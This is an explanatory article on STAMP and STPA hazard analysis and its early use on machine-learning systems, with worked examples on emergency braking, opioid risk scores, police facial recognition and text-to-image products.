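# Early applications of STAMP and STPA hazard analysis to machine learning systems

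## What STAMP and STPA are, and what changes when a part is learned

STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of why accidents happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method based on STAMP that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the model in 2004 and has since developed the method with students and colleagues. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that engineers use STPA widely in aviation, defence and the car industry, but much less in the process industry. From about 2015, researchers also tried it on systems that contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

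### Accidents as failures of control

Older safety methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a pressurised tank in their STPA handbook. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hit people nearby. Engineers try to break the chain, for instance with thicker metal or a coating against rust, which works well for a tank. But *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the 2004 paper in which Leveson set out STAMP, argued that software and growing complexity had made another kind of accident more common, one in which no part fails.

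*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) uses the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, as its first example. The lander slowed its descent with engines, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. Leveson and Thomas add that the software perhaps should not have been running at that point, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up, even though the legs behaved as designed and the software met its requirements.

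Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks. A part fails when it does not meet its requirements, and its reliability is the probability that it will meet them over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, so a chemical plant can reliably make its product and still be unsafe because it leaks poison into the neighbourhood. An engineer can establish how reliable a single valve is, but Leveson wrote in 2004 that it is meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. Safety is a property of the whole system that arises from the way its parts interact.

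On this view, a system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. One such constraint is that the descent engines must stay on until the lander reaches the surface. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or nothing enforces it. Controllers, which may be software, people or organisations, enforce the constraints. Leveson, drawing on the cybernetician Ross Ashby, says that any controller needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. This process model represents the current state of the process, and may be a single temperature in a thermostat or a pilot's mental picture of the aircraft. Many accidents begin when the process model stops matching the real state of the process. The lander's software had a goal, could act and received signals, but its model held the value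 "landed" while the craft was falling.

Controllers also form a hierarchy. A flight computer controls the aircraft, the crew controls the computer, the airline oversees the crew, and a regulator oversees the airline. Commands and rules pass down, and measurements and reports come back up. Leveson's general diagram shows two such hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. Delays matter at every level, since a standard can take years to change while the technology it covers moves on. Following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, Leveson also argues that organisations under pressure to cut costs drift towards the limits of safe behaviour, through steps that each look reasonable to the people who take them. Safety therefore needs continuous work, even when the initial design is sound.

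Leveson and Thomas write that STAMP includes all the causes in older models and adds others. This is nearly true by definition, because they count everything from redundant equipment to insurance, law and workplace culture as control. Such a broad definition makes the model hard to refute, so the way to judge it is by the analyses people do with it.

### The four steps, worked on an emergency brake

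STPA has four steps, and an automatic emergency brake is simple enough to illustrate them all. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system as one that brakes the car by itself when a collision is close and the driver does nothing or reacts too slowly. In this example, the system has a radar that measures the distance and speed of objects ahead, and a controller that a programmer wrote from a specification.

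The analyst starts with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. It can be a death, but also a leak of data or damage to a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. For the brake, one of each will do:

- Loss L-1: people in or near the car die or suffer injury.
- Hazard H-1: the car comes too close to another vehicle, a person or an object (leads to L-1).

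A hazard must describe the whole system, so "the radar fails" is not a hazard. It is one possible cause, and an analyst who starts from it will easily overlook others. A hazard must also be something the designers can influence. They cannot stop a child from running into the road, but they can decide how the car responds. Finally, a hazard must be a state that nobody wants. "The car is moving" may come before a death, but it doesn't qualify because a car that never moves is useless. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards at most. Inverting H-1 already gives a requirement for the car as a whole, which is to keep a safe distance.

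The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. For the brake, the driver is at the top. The driver can press the brake pedal, press the accelerator or switch the emergency system off, and gets feedback from a view of the road and a warning light. Below the driver is the emergency-brake controller, which has a single control action, "brake". The brakes and the moving car are at the bottom. The controller receives radar readings and the car's speed as feedback. Its process model includes whether an object is in the car's path, how far away it is, and how fast the gap is closing. Its rule is to brake when the gap shrinks to the distance the car needs to stop.

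For a stationary object, that distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold, and a the car's deceleration. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the distance is 3 + 15 = 18 metres.

The diagram shows which commands and signals can pass, but not whether they arrive or whether anyone obeys them. It can still expose flaws on its own. Here two controllers act on the same brakes, so the designers must decide what happens if the driver accelerates while the emergency system is braking.

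In the third step the analyst takes each control action and looks for the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action, or UCA:

| Type | Unsafe control action for "brake" (each leads to H-1) |
|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: The controller does not brake when an object is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted. |
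| Provided | UCA-2: The controller brakes hard when the path is clear and another vehicle follows close behind. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The controller starts to brake only after the gap has become shorter than the stopping distance. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | UCA-4: The controller releases the brakes while the car is still closing on the object. |

Every entry needs a context, because whether braking is safe depends on what is on the road. The context must be the true state of the road. The analyst considers the controller's estimate of that state in the next step, among the causes. An entry stays even if the driver might step in, because the analyst assumes the worst case throughout. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, though the second includes variants such as braking too weakly or unevenly.

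The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain how these things could happen. There are two kinds. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command or withholds a needed one. In the second, it gives the right command but the command doesn't have its proper effect, as when the car slides on ice. Leveson and Thomas list four possible causes for the first kind: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller, and a wrong process model. In one of their examples of a wrong process model, an aircraft's wheel-speed signals can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system works, and the brake controller then wrongly registers the plane as stopped.

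In one scenario for UCA-1, the specification requires the controller to discard radar echoes from stationary objects, since road signs and parked cars would otherwise trigger the brakes. The radar correctly measures a stalled car in the lane ahead, but the controller discards the echo. The process model therefore holds the value "path clear", so the controller does not brake and the car gets too close to the stalled one. An analyst who had only listed "radar failure" would have missed this scenario, because the radar works.

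The analyst can now state a constraint for the controller: *it must start to brake for any object in the car's path, moving or still, before the gap falls below the stopping distance* (prevents UCA-1 and UCA-3). At 54 km/h the stopping distance is 18 metres, and an engineer can test the constraint by driving at a dummy car. But it conflicts with the constraint against needless braking (UCA-2). The old rule existed to prevent needless braking, and simply deleting it would bring the problem back. Such conflicts are common. Leveson mentions train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. For the brake, the designers might add a sensor that distinguishes the lane from the roadside. This adds new feedback to the control structure, so the analyst repeats the analysis.

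### FMEA, HAZOP and CAST

STPA is usually compared with two older methods. In a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part or step can fail and score each failure. For the brake, they would list a dead radar, a broken wire and a stuck valve. In a Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "more" or "none" to each flow or function and asks what the deviation would do. The team would find "no braking" and "late braking", which are much like UCA-1 and UCA-3, so the tables can look alike. But an FMEA starts from things that break, and a HAZOP starts from departures from the intended design. In the stalled-car scenario, nothing broke, and the system was designed to discard the echo. A careful FMEA or HAZOP team might still notice the problem, but STPA directs the analyst to look for it.

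How much more STPA finds than older methods is less certain than its developers have sometimes suggested. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in many comparisons STPA had always found every cause the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Eight years later Leveson was more guarded about HAZOP, writing that there were very few scientific comparisons, that the published ones had weaknesses, and that costs still needed to be compared. The comparison Leveson rates highest is from a fertilizer plant, where a HAZOP team produced 436 actions but overlooked a missing valve cutoff that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing of the fire, identified its causes in less than half the time. The result is striking, but it comes from a single plant where the HAZOP had already missed something, so it cannot show how often HAZOPs miss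 things.

STAMP also has a method for analyzing past accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), in which investigators ask why the controls in place did not prevent the accident.

### What a learned component changes

A learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification, could replace the radar rule. In this example, it is a neural network that receives camera images and outputs "object in path" or "path clear". Its developers collect and label images, adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, test it on further images, and install it. Qi and colleagues describe these stages as a cycle, because data from use can go into the next round of training.

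Much of the analysis stays the same when a part is learned, including the loss, the hazard and the table of unsafe control actions. The table is based on the true state of the road, not on how the controller determines it. The difficulty comes in the fourth step, when the analyst asks why the network output "path clear" with a pedestrian in front of the car.

With the radar, the analyst could read the rule about standing objects and see what was wrong with it. The network's developers can write down its purpose and require that it miss no more than a certain share of pedestrians. But nobody has written down how to get from the pixels to the answer, and a permitted error rate does not show which pedestrians the network will miss. Leveson observed in 2011 that where there are no requirements, stated or assumed, there can be no failure, since any behaviour is then acceptable. The handbook's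 list of causes has the same problem. It distinguishes an algorithm that was implemented wrongly from one that was specified wrongly, but a trained network has no specified algorithm to compare the result with.

A network can also give a wrong answer when the camera is clean, the chip works and the internal numbers are exactly those that training produced. STAMP suits this case better than a method that starts from broken parts. The case resembles the loss of the Mars lander, but Leveson holds that software contributes to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in its setting, and no developer intended the network to overlook the pedestrian. After the lander's loss, engineers could identify the missing requirement and add it. The network's developers can add images of similar pedestrians and train it again, but this may also change its answers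 to other images, so they have to test the whole network again.

The causes may also arise during development, long before the failure. Qi and colleagues point out that an error can originate in data collection, the training process or the network's architecture, and that observing failures in operation will not fully reveal its origin. Suppose the data team gathered nearly all its images by day, and months later the car misses people at night. In STAMP's terms, the team was a controller, its choice of images was a control action, and it lacked feedback about night driving. Leveson's 2004 diagram can represent these causes because it includes a control hierarchy for development beside the one for operation. But the analyst has to draw the development hierarchy, and a control loop of radar, controller and brakes leaves it out.

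The early studies of learned systems, by date:

- From 2017: analyses of self-driving vehicles, in which learned parts report what is on the road.
- 2022 and 2023: prescription risk scores, in work by Jatho and colleagues, and facial recognition.
- 2023: text-to-image products, in work by Rismani and colleagues.
- 2023: a survey by Qi and colleagues of 31 papers published since 2015, with an extension of STPA to training and to the layers of a network.

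## Defining the losses: prescription risk scores and facial recognition

The first step in an STPA is to decide which outcomes count as losses. If an outcome is left out, no later step directs analysts to look for its causes. For the emergency brake the choice was easy, because nobody disputes that a death or an injury is a loss.

Some engineers had already looked beyond physical accidents. Qi and colleagues cite Shapiro's adaptation of STPA to privacy and a study that tried it on eHealth. Antoine's 2013 MIT thesis used STPA to review the risks of a medical device. Neither the eHealth study nor the thesis was about machine learning. A University of York project on machine learning in intensive care used other methods.

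Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, analyzed two systems with learned components and counted social and ethical harms as losses in their own right. Four of the five authors, who worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, had presented one of the cases in November 2022 in *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, a workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They argue that developers test a model as a component, for accuracy, robustness or a fairness metric, while much of the harm comes from how doctors, police and agencies use its output. Their lists of losses started from a taxonomy of algorithmic harms by Shelby and colleagues.

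### Prescription risk scores

US states track prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs in databases known as Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs. In many states, software turns a patient's record into a risk score, which a doctor or pharmacist sees before prescribing or dispensing. Jatho and colleagues found that a learned score was a major part of the programme in 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia). Appriss developed the leading product, NarxCare, which Bamboo Health now maintains. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that NarxCare reaches 52 of the 54 US programmes.

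The team for this case had five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They had no access to a scoring system or its data. They worked from user manuals, pharmacy workflows, legal references and training documents, and from research that had rebuilt similar models. They first listed 30 losses and then merged them into five:

| Loss | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or disability | Patient deaths, untreated pain, further physical or mental injury |
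| Disparity of benefit or harm | Unequal access to treatment or jobs, unfair labels, worse service for some groups |
| Social or economic injury | Damage to reputation, work or family; loss of privacy |
| Damage to the quality of healthcare | Doctors who drop patients, less freedom of clinical judgement, fewer doctors to turn to |
| Coerced crime or unsafe treatment | Patients who turn to illegal supplies, more attention from the police |

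Social losses are harder to work with than physical ones. Disparity, unlike death, is a matter of degree, and Jatho and colleagues set no limit for it. Until someone decides how large a difference between groups is unacceptable, an engineer cannot turn this loss into a constraint as testable as the brake's 18 metres. Merging the losses into a shorter list also removed explicit mention of doctors' and pharmacists' licences and insurance premiums, although fear of losing a licence is one reason a doctor might drop a patient.

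The team derived 11 hazards from the five losses. Over-prescribing and under-prescribing are both on the list, so moving the threshold for a "high" score reduces one hazard and increases the other. Other entries fit the method less well. "Problematic/biased data" is a possible cause, like a failed radar, rather than a state of the whole system. Abandonment, in which a doctor stops treating a patient, appears under both the hazards and the losses.

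The control structure has seven main loops, and the team analyzed the two they judged to have the most impact. One covers the developers' decisions about the problem and the data. The other is patient care, where the control action is the score itself. Treating the score as a control action makes sense even though it only gives advice. Most states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the monitoring software before prescribing controlled drugs, and they can lose their licence if they don't, according to WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021).

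The team also changed one of the four types of unsafe control action. A brake can stop too soon, but a score has a size and no duration, so they asked instead whether it was too low or too high. The two loops gave 13 unsafe control actions. Nine concern the developers' decisions, and four concern the score:

- With no score, the system shows zero, and a doctor may over-prescribe to a patient who is susceptible to addiction.
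- With a score, a doctor may drop the patient or withhold the most effective treatment, or the patient may give up on the medical system.
- A score that is too low can lead to over-prescribing.
- A score that is too high can lead to under-prescribing and to abandonment.

The entry for providing a score gives no context, so a reader can't tell which patients a score is dangerous for and which it is useful for. An engineer would have to go back to the causes to write a requirement from it.

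WIRED describes the case of Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan with endometriosis, who went to hospital in severe pain in July 2020. On her fourth day there, a staff member mentioned high scores in her chart, stopped her opioids and discharged her. Two weeks later her gynaecologist stopped treating her, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation: her two sick dogs took opioids and sedatives, and vets' prescriptions go under the owner's name. Appriss says that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a score. In STPA's terms, this would be a wrong process model. The prescriptions in the database were accurate and the software calculated correctly, but the record combined three patients' prescriptions as if they were one patient's. The team's 11 hazards include "Inappropriately scored - high", but their tables contain nothing as specific as pets' prescriptions.

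### Diversion, overdose and the purpose of the score

Jatho and colleagues' first finding is that the score's purpose differs from its stated goal of reducing opioid addiction and preventing overdoses. They write that the score is instead aimed at minimizing drug diversion, which means selling or abusing prescription drugs or using them for purposes the prescriber did not intend.

This description fits some of NarxCare's measures better than others. NarxCare looks for signs of "drug shopping", such as visits to many pharmacies, which do relate to diversion. But it also produces an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999, which McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* as the patient's risk of unintentional overdose death. Jatho and colleagues themselves quote state manuals that call key variables predictive of such deaths.

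They then suggest that reducing diversion could even increase deaths. Their evidence is that diversion and opioid prescribing fell markedly as states adopted monitoring, while the overall overdose death rate rose. According to WIRED, the amount of opioids doctors prescribed fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020, while the overdose death rate at least doubled.

These trends could have separate causes. The law professor Jennifer Oliva, a strong critic of the scores, writes in *Dosing Discrimination* that illicit drugs such as fentanyl, methamphetamine and cocaine drove most of the overdose deaths in 2020. Some of those who died may have turned to illegal drugs after losing a prescription. But a more dangerous illegal supply would have raised the death rate even if doctors had not changed their prescribing.

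A better test compares states that introduced monitoring laws at different times. *The economics of pain management* (Kilby, 2016) did this and found that restrictions on prescribing reduced opioid overdose deaths by about 12%. Jatho and colleagues cite this thesis but do not mention the result, which is evidence against their suggestion. WIRED's account of the research also omits it. Kilby also found more pain among hospital patients, more missed workdays and higher medical spending. The costs were about $12.1 billion a year, compared with $7.3 billion in benefits from lives saved. In the short run, people replaced prescription opioids with heroin, which is close to the mechanism Jatho and colleagues have in mind. The monitoring databases in the study date from 2004 to 2014, so the 12% figure may not hold for the later fentanyl years. It also measures the effect of monitoring laws, not of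 a learned score.

A loss scenario only has to be possible, so the analysis can include this one without relying on the claim about national deaths. WIRED cites research in which patients whose long-term opioid prescriptions were stopped without good alternative care had nearly three times the risk of overdose death. These patients may have differed from others to begin with, so the association doesn't prove that stopping the prescriptions raised the risk, but it is reason enough to look for a safeguard.

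Even if the score predicted overdoses perfectly, a doctor with a patient in pain would still not know whether refusing the prescription would make an overdose more or less likely. Kilby, who later built a model like NarxCare's, told WIRED that a high score had no correlation with how much a patient's chance of addiction would fall. In one case WIRED reported, several pharmacies refused to supply Ryan Ward, a recovery advocate in Florida, with buprenorphine, a medicine that prevents overdoses. A pharmacist who did fill the prescription found that Ward had a very high Overdose Risk Score.

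McElfresh and colleagues found no document that defines which outcomes NarxCare should improve, and no clinical evaluation of the Overdose Risk Score. For comparison, they describe STORM, a model that the US veterans' health service uses for similar predictions. Its developers stated which outcomes it should change, and researchers ran randomized evaluations of its effect on patients. STORM has faults, including worse predictions for older, non-white and female veterans, but its operators have feedback about what happens to the people it scores.

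### Error rates for a million patients

The other problem Jatho and colleagues stress is the number of errors, using figures from Kilby's later model. Kilby could not inspect NarxCare's algorithm and had no access to the state databases, so she used insurance claims. WIRED reports that the claims covered about 7 million people with employer insurance between 2005 and 2012, some 23,000 of whom had an opioid addiction. It also reports that Kilby trained the model on people diagnosed with opioid use disorder after an opioid prescription, and left out the 56% whose addiction came before it. A true positive is therefore someone with a high score and a diagnosis, and the figures do not measure overdoses or diversion.

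Among the 1% of people with the highest scores, 11% were true positives. Jatho and colleagues add that these made up 37% of all true cases. For 1,000,000 patients, this gives:

| | Diagnosis | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | about 1,870 | about 988,130 | 990,000 |
| Total | about 2,970 | about 997,030 | 1,000,000 |

Dividing 1,100 by 0.37 gives about 3,000 cases in total, or about 0.3% of patients. WIRED reports a similar rate before exclusions, 23,000 in 7 million, so the two accounts' figures are at least compatible.

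By this count, the model wrongly flags 8,900 people and misses about 1,870. The people wrongly flagged have no diagnosis in their records, but some may have an addiction that no doctor has recorded. Jatho and colleagues describe the true cases as patients who need the intervention that the score should help to target. The data don't establish this need, because a diagnosis doesn't show that a different prescribing decision would have helped.

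A person in the model's top 1% is 37 times as likely as the average patient to have a diagnosis, but addiction is so rare in this population that most flags are still wrong. The model correctly classifies about 98.9% of the million patients, and a model that flagged nobody would correctly classify about 99.7%, so overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. Flagging the top 5% instead does not help much, because fewer than 5% of those flags are correct. At most 2,500 of the 50,000 flagged people are true cases. Compared with flagging the top 1%, that adds no more than 1,400 true cases and at least 38,600 false alarms.

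Later work on similar scores also found many false alarms. *Algorithmic Opacity in Opioid Risk Scoring* followed NarxCare's technical specifications and found that between 1% and 32% of flags were correct, compared with a reported benchmark of 75%. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* says that doctors using a score from the medical records company Epic should expect about one in ten flagged patients to have an adverse outcome.

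Designers can do this arithmetic without STPA, but the method adds a record of the losses that the errors can lead to. The team's hazard table links excessive false positives to four of the five losses and excessive false negatives to two. With the table, a designer can look for protection outside the model, such as a rule against pharmacists refusing a prescription because of the score alone.

### Facial recognition and the development team

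Jatho and colleagues' other case is police use of facial recognition. An investigator submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the software searches a database for similar faces. More than 3,200 state and local agencies reported using the technology by 2016. The FBI received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month. Jatho and colleagues found no standard US guidance on its use. In some agencies a trained team checks the results, while in others a single investigator with little or no training does the search.

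Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert did this analysis, and four of the five had also worked on the prescription case. They again relied mainly on public sources, such as patents, company descriptions and government testimony, and had limited access to a system for evaluation.

Jatho and colleagues divided the losses into two lists, mainly because short lists were easier to work with. The five individual losses are physical harm or harassment, lost opportunities such as a job or a college place after a wrongful arrest, lost time and money, lost confidence in the justice system, and lost privacy. The four societal losses are loss of justice, waste of public resources, loss of opportunity for a whole population group, and loss of privacy through a surveillance state or the perception of one. The division also makes sense because an investigator can find a wrongful arrest by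 examining a single case, while a higher error rate for one group only becomes visible across many cases.

From these losses they derived 21 hazards, about twice as many as Leveson and Thomas advise. The hazards include a wrongful warrant, a false match, and an investigator who trusts the results too much. Several entries, such as operator error and mislabelled photographs, are again causes rather than states of the whole system.

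The control structure has two sides. One represents the system in operation, the other its development, and each controls the recognition algorithm at the bottom. On the development side, the team that builds the system is the controller. It controls three processes: framing the problem and choosing data; modelling; and deployment with later monitoring. Each decision in these processes is a control action, so the analyst can ask the usual questions about it. For the decision to update the photo database, for example, the answers are:

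- If the team does not update it, the photographs go out of date as people age, and new adults are missing.
- If the team does update it, new photographs may carry wrong labels, or someone may tamper with them.
- If the updates are too rare or too frequent, the same problems follow from one side or the other.

This side corresponds to the development hierarchy in Leveson's diagram. Qi and colleagues also extended STPA into training in the same month, using a different method. The approach of Jatho and colleagues has the advantage that people who know nothing about neural networks can follow it, and that it covers choices made before training starts.

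All 32 unsafe control actions in the facial recognition case come from the development side. Jatho and colleagues trace how one of them, a failure to define success metrics that account for social and ethical effects, could lead to a wrongful arrest. If the developers never measure the harm of a false match, the results may reach an investigator without any warning about their limits. The investigator then trusts them too much, a witness wrongly confirms the match, a judge issues a warrant, and police arrest someone who only looks like the suspect.

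The scenario is plausible, but most of it takes place on the operational side. The investigator, the witness and the judge could each have stopped the arrest, yet the tables list no unsafe control actions for any of them. An agency that wanted to know when a match should count as grounds for a warrant would have to analyze the operational side itself.

Some entries also need more context before a developer could use them. According to one entry, a threshold set too low will produce missed matches and a threshold set too high will produce false matches. This is correct if the threshold is the maximum difference allowed between two faces, but the effects are reversed if it is the minimum similarity required.

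### The 5,400 New Yorkers

To show why high accuracy may not be enough, Jatho and colleagues imagine police using a system with 99.9% accuracy on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City. An error rate of 0.1% would then misidentify 5,400 people on average. They give no source for the number of adults, and the example assumes that police search for every adult exactly once. At the same error rate, the FBI's 9,000 requests a month would produce about nine errors. The calculation also counts missed matches and false matches together, although only a false match puts an innocent person under suspicion.

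A more serious difficulty is what "accuracy" refers to. The paper quotes one company's claim of more than 99% accuracy for all demographic groups, and cites a test by the US standards agency NIST. That test is titled "Verification", which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A police search compares one photograph with a whole database. If the database holds N other people and each comparison has a chance f of a false match, the expected number of false matches per search is N × f. With 5.4 million people and a 0.1% chance, a single search would produce 5,400 false matches on average. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would still produce about five.

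The team's hazard list is a better guide to the risk here than the New York calculation. The software may show an investigator only the best few candidates, not thousands of faces. But one of the listed hazards is "Actual Perpetrator Not in Database", and in that case every candidate is the wrong person, however accurate the software is.

Jatho and colleagues argue more soundly that accuracy above 99% for everyone can still leave large differences in error rates between groups. If accuracy is 99.9% for one group and 99.1% for another, the second group has nine times the error rate of the first.

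### Prior knowledge, the choice of team and changing behaviour

Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that critics had already identified the mismatch between the prescription score and its goal. Oliva had argued that law enforcement agencies created the monitoring programmes and never meant them to improve patients' health. The authors reply that STPA revealed the issue in its first steps, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial effort to find it. The comparison is unfair because the team drew on published research to understand the system. Nobody ran a blind test like the one at the fertilizer plant. Jatho and colleagues also call the method repeatable, but they report only one analysis of each system, and the two teams shared most of their members.

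In a footnote, they write that the team's expertise limits an STPA much more than it limits a conventional safety analysis, and they credit the sociologist with improving both studies. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the analysis produces the wrongful-arrest scenario "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection", because analysts get only the questions from the tables and have to think of the answers themselves.

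Neither team included a doctor, pharmacist, patient, police officer or defence lawyer, so the researchers decided what counted as a loss on the stakeholders' behalf. In the text-to-image study, artists named losses themselves. The prescription team did well with documents alone, and its long list of losses includes pharmacies turning patients away. But the causes of losses are harder to find in documents, and a few interviews with patients might have uncovered the problem with pets' prescriptions.

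People also change their behaviour when someone measures it. Jatho and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A doctor whose patients' scores add up to a rating has a reason to avoid patients with high scores, whatever treatment they need. They say STPA helps because it shows where in the control structure this can happen, and they give abandonment by doctors and refusals by pharmacists as examples. This is an advantage over testing the model alone, but finding out how many doctors will react this way, or how soon, requires following the patients. When asked at a 2021 webinar whether Appriss was measuring NarxCare's effects on patients' lives, its manager of data science said the company was still looking for data that would allow it to do so.

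## Setting the boundary: text-to-image systems

After listing the losses, the analyst decides what belongs inside the system boundary. The people, machines and activities inside it can have hazards and unsafe control actions, and the analyst treats everything outside it as surroundings. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a company repairing a roof. The company can fence that roof to keep its workers from falling off, but it can't fence the neighbour's roof, which is therefore outside the boundary.

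The rest of the analysis depends on where the analyst sets the boundary. If the boundary contains only the car on the road, the analyst will not consider what happens when the data team chooses poor training images.

A text-to-image model, which generates pictures from a written description called a prompt, is harder to draw a boundary around than an emergency brake, which has a single purpose. The model can produce a storyboard, a birthday card or a fake news photograph. Each use involves different people and can go wrong in different ways, and the developers can't know in advance what everyone will do with the model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that a boundary around "use of the demo" is too vague, because the analyst can't tell whether anyone inside it has control over a given hazard. The difficulty extends beyond image models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points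 out that most risk management standards for AI predate today's general-purpose systems and were meant for narrower ones.

### Workshops, interviews and six losses

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues from McGill University and Google Research drew three narrow boundaries around a text-to-image product and analyzed each one separately with both STPA and FMEA. They left both methods unchanged to see whether the standard steps would uncover social and ethical risks. Some of them had already interviewed practitioners, who wanted a more systematic way to manage such risks.

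The researchers pieced together a typical text-to-image system from workshops, interviews and published descriptions of existing models, rather than analyzing one company's product. Fifteen artists from six countries, among them filmmakers, art curators and digital artists, took part in three 90-minute workshops. All had used text-to-image models in their work. They described how they used the models and which values mattered most to them as artists, then discussed possible harms and how to reduce them. To start the discussion of harms, a researcher presented the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues that Jatho and colleagues also used.

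The researchers also held one-hour interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models or managed their release. The interviewer asked them not to reveal anything confidential, which probably limited what they could say about how their companies work.

The researchers derived six losses from the values that artists and developers named, and used them at all three boundaries. The losses are less creativity, less diversity in the images, less accessibility (fewer people can use the product), lower efficiency, poorer quality, and damage to the reputation of the artist or the company.

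These losses mostly concern people who make or use the product. The list omits the loss to someone who appears in a sexual image without consent. The researchers mention such images as a possible result of poor filtering, but they link their hazard "harmful content" only to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation.

The losses also omit two of the artists' own concerns that Rismani and colleagues cite, namely that developers train models on artists' work and that the models threaten artists' livelihoods. The boundary partly explains this omission, because the first analysis starts once a team has selected its source datasets and leaves out how anyone obtained the pictures. To study the use of artworks without permission, an analyst would have to move the boundary back to data collection.

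### Training data, filters and a filmmaker

The table shows what the researchers examined at each boundary. The "responsible-ML team" sets ethical and legal conditions, and the "product team" develops the model for the product.

| | Preparing training data | Joining the model to its filters | A filmmaker's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Create a dataset for training | Create a demo for public and creative use | Help an artist make a video for a client |
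| Hazards | Low-quality text-image pairs; harmful content; a dataset that lacks diversity | An image that doesn't match the prompt; no image; an unsafe image | No video; a video that doesn't meet the client's requirements; a video that spreads false and harmful information |
| Controllers | Responsible-ML team, product team, automatic data filters | Responsible-ML team, product team, prompt filter, image model, image filter | Client, filmmaker, viewer, demo, finished video |
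| Control actions examined | Set filtering requirements; set dataset requirements; design filters; choose filter thresholds | Set thresholds for the two filters; design new versions of both; set the model's parameters; set limits on what it generates | Give requirements; enter prompts; send the viewer a message |
| Unsafe control actions | 22 | 16 | 9 |
| FMEA failure modes | 22 | 14 | 11 |

For the first boundary, the researchers relied on the public description of the dataset behind Parti, a Google model. Its developers filtered the data in six steps, removing sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, text that didn't match its image, and text that was mostly numbers. The researchers examined four of the six control actions in the control structure, leaving out the other two to focus on data processing rather than collection.

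At the second boundary, a filter checks the prompt for adult content. The model then generates 16 images, and another filter checks those. Real products may use more filters, but two were enough for an illustration. The analysis covers six control actions here, counting each filter's threshold and design separately.

The third boundary deals with open-ended use by limiting the analysis to a single use. A filmmaker generates images for a storyboard, shows it to a client and then makes the video. The usual questions about unsafe control actions work surprisingly well for prompts. The filmmaker may be unable to enter a prompt because the filter blocks it, enter one that produces dull images, put the words in the wrong order, or give up after the first few attempts.

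They work less well for the finished video, which the researchers treat as a controller that sends the viewer a "call to action". A video can persuade viewers but can't constrain them, and it gets no feedback on how they respond. Whoever decides to publish the video controls what viewers see. The list of unsafe control actions for this boundary also contains a record-keeping error, with columns for four hazards when the study defines only three. The entry for a video that spreads misinformation is linked only to the undefined fourth hazard, even though the third hazard describes exactly this problem.

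The same fault can look different depending on where the boundary is set. In the second analysis, a prompt filter that blocks too much is a poor design by the responsible-ML team, which can change it. In the third, the problem is that a filmmaker can't enter a prompt and can only try other words. An analysis that used only the third boundary could easily end with advice on writing prompts instead of changes to the filter.

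### The requirement that came too late

One finding at the first boundary shows how the steps connect. The responsible-ML team decides what the filters should remove from the training data, and the product team then designs the filters. In the control structure, "set requirements for data filtering" is therefore a control action that the responsible-ML team applies to the product team. The researchers went through the types of unsafe control action and, under "too late", identified the case where the responsible-ML team provides its requirements too late in the process.

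The product team then can't build the necessary filters in time. According to Rismani and colleagues, this can lead to all three hazards: the dataset may contain poor text-image pairs, harmful content or too narrow a range of people and cultures. Between them, these hazards lead to all six losses.

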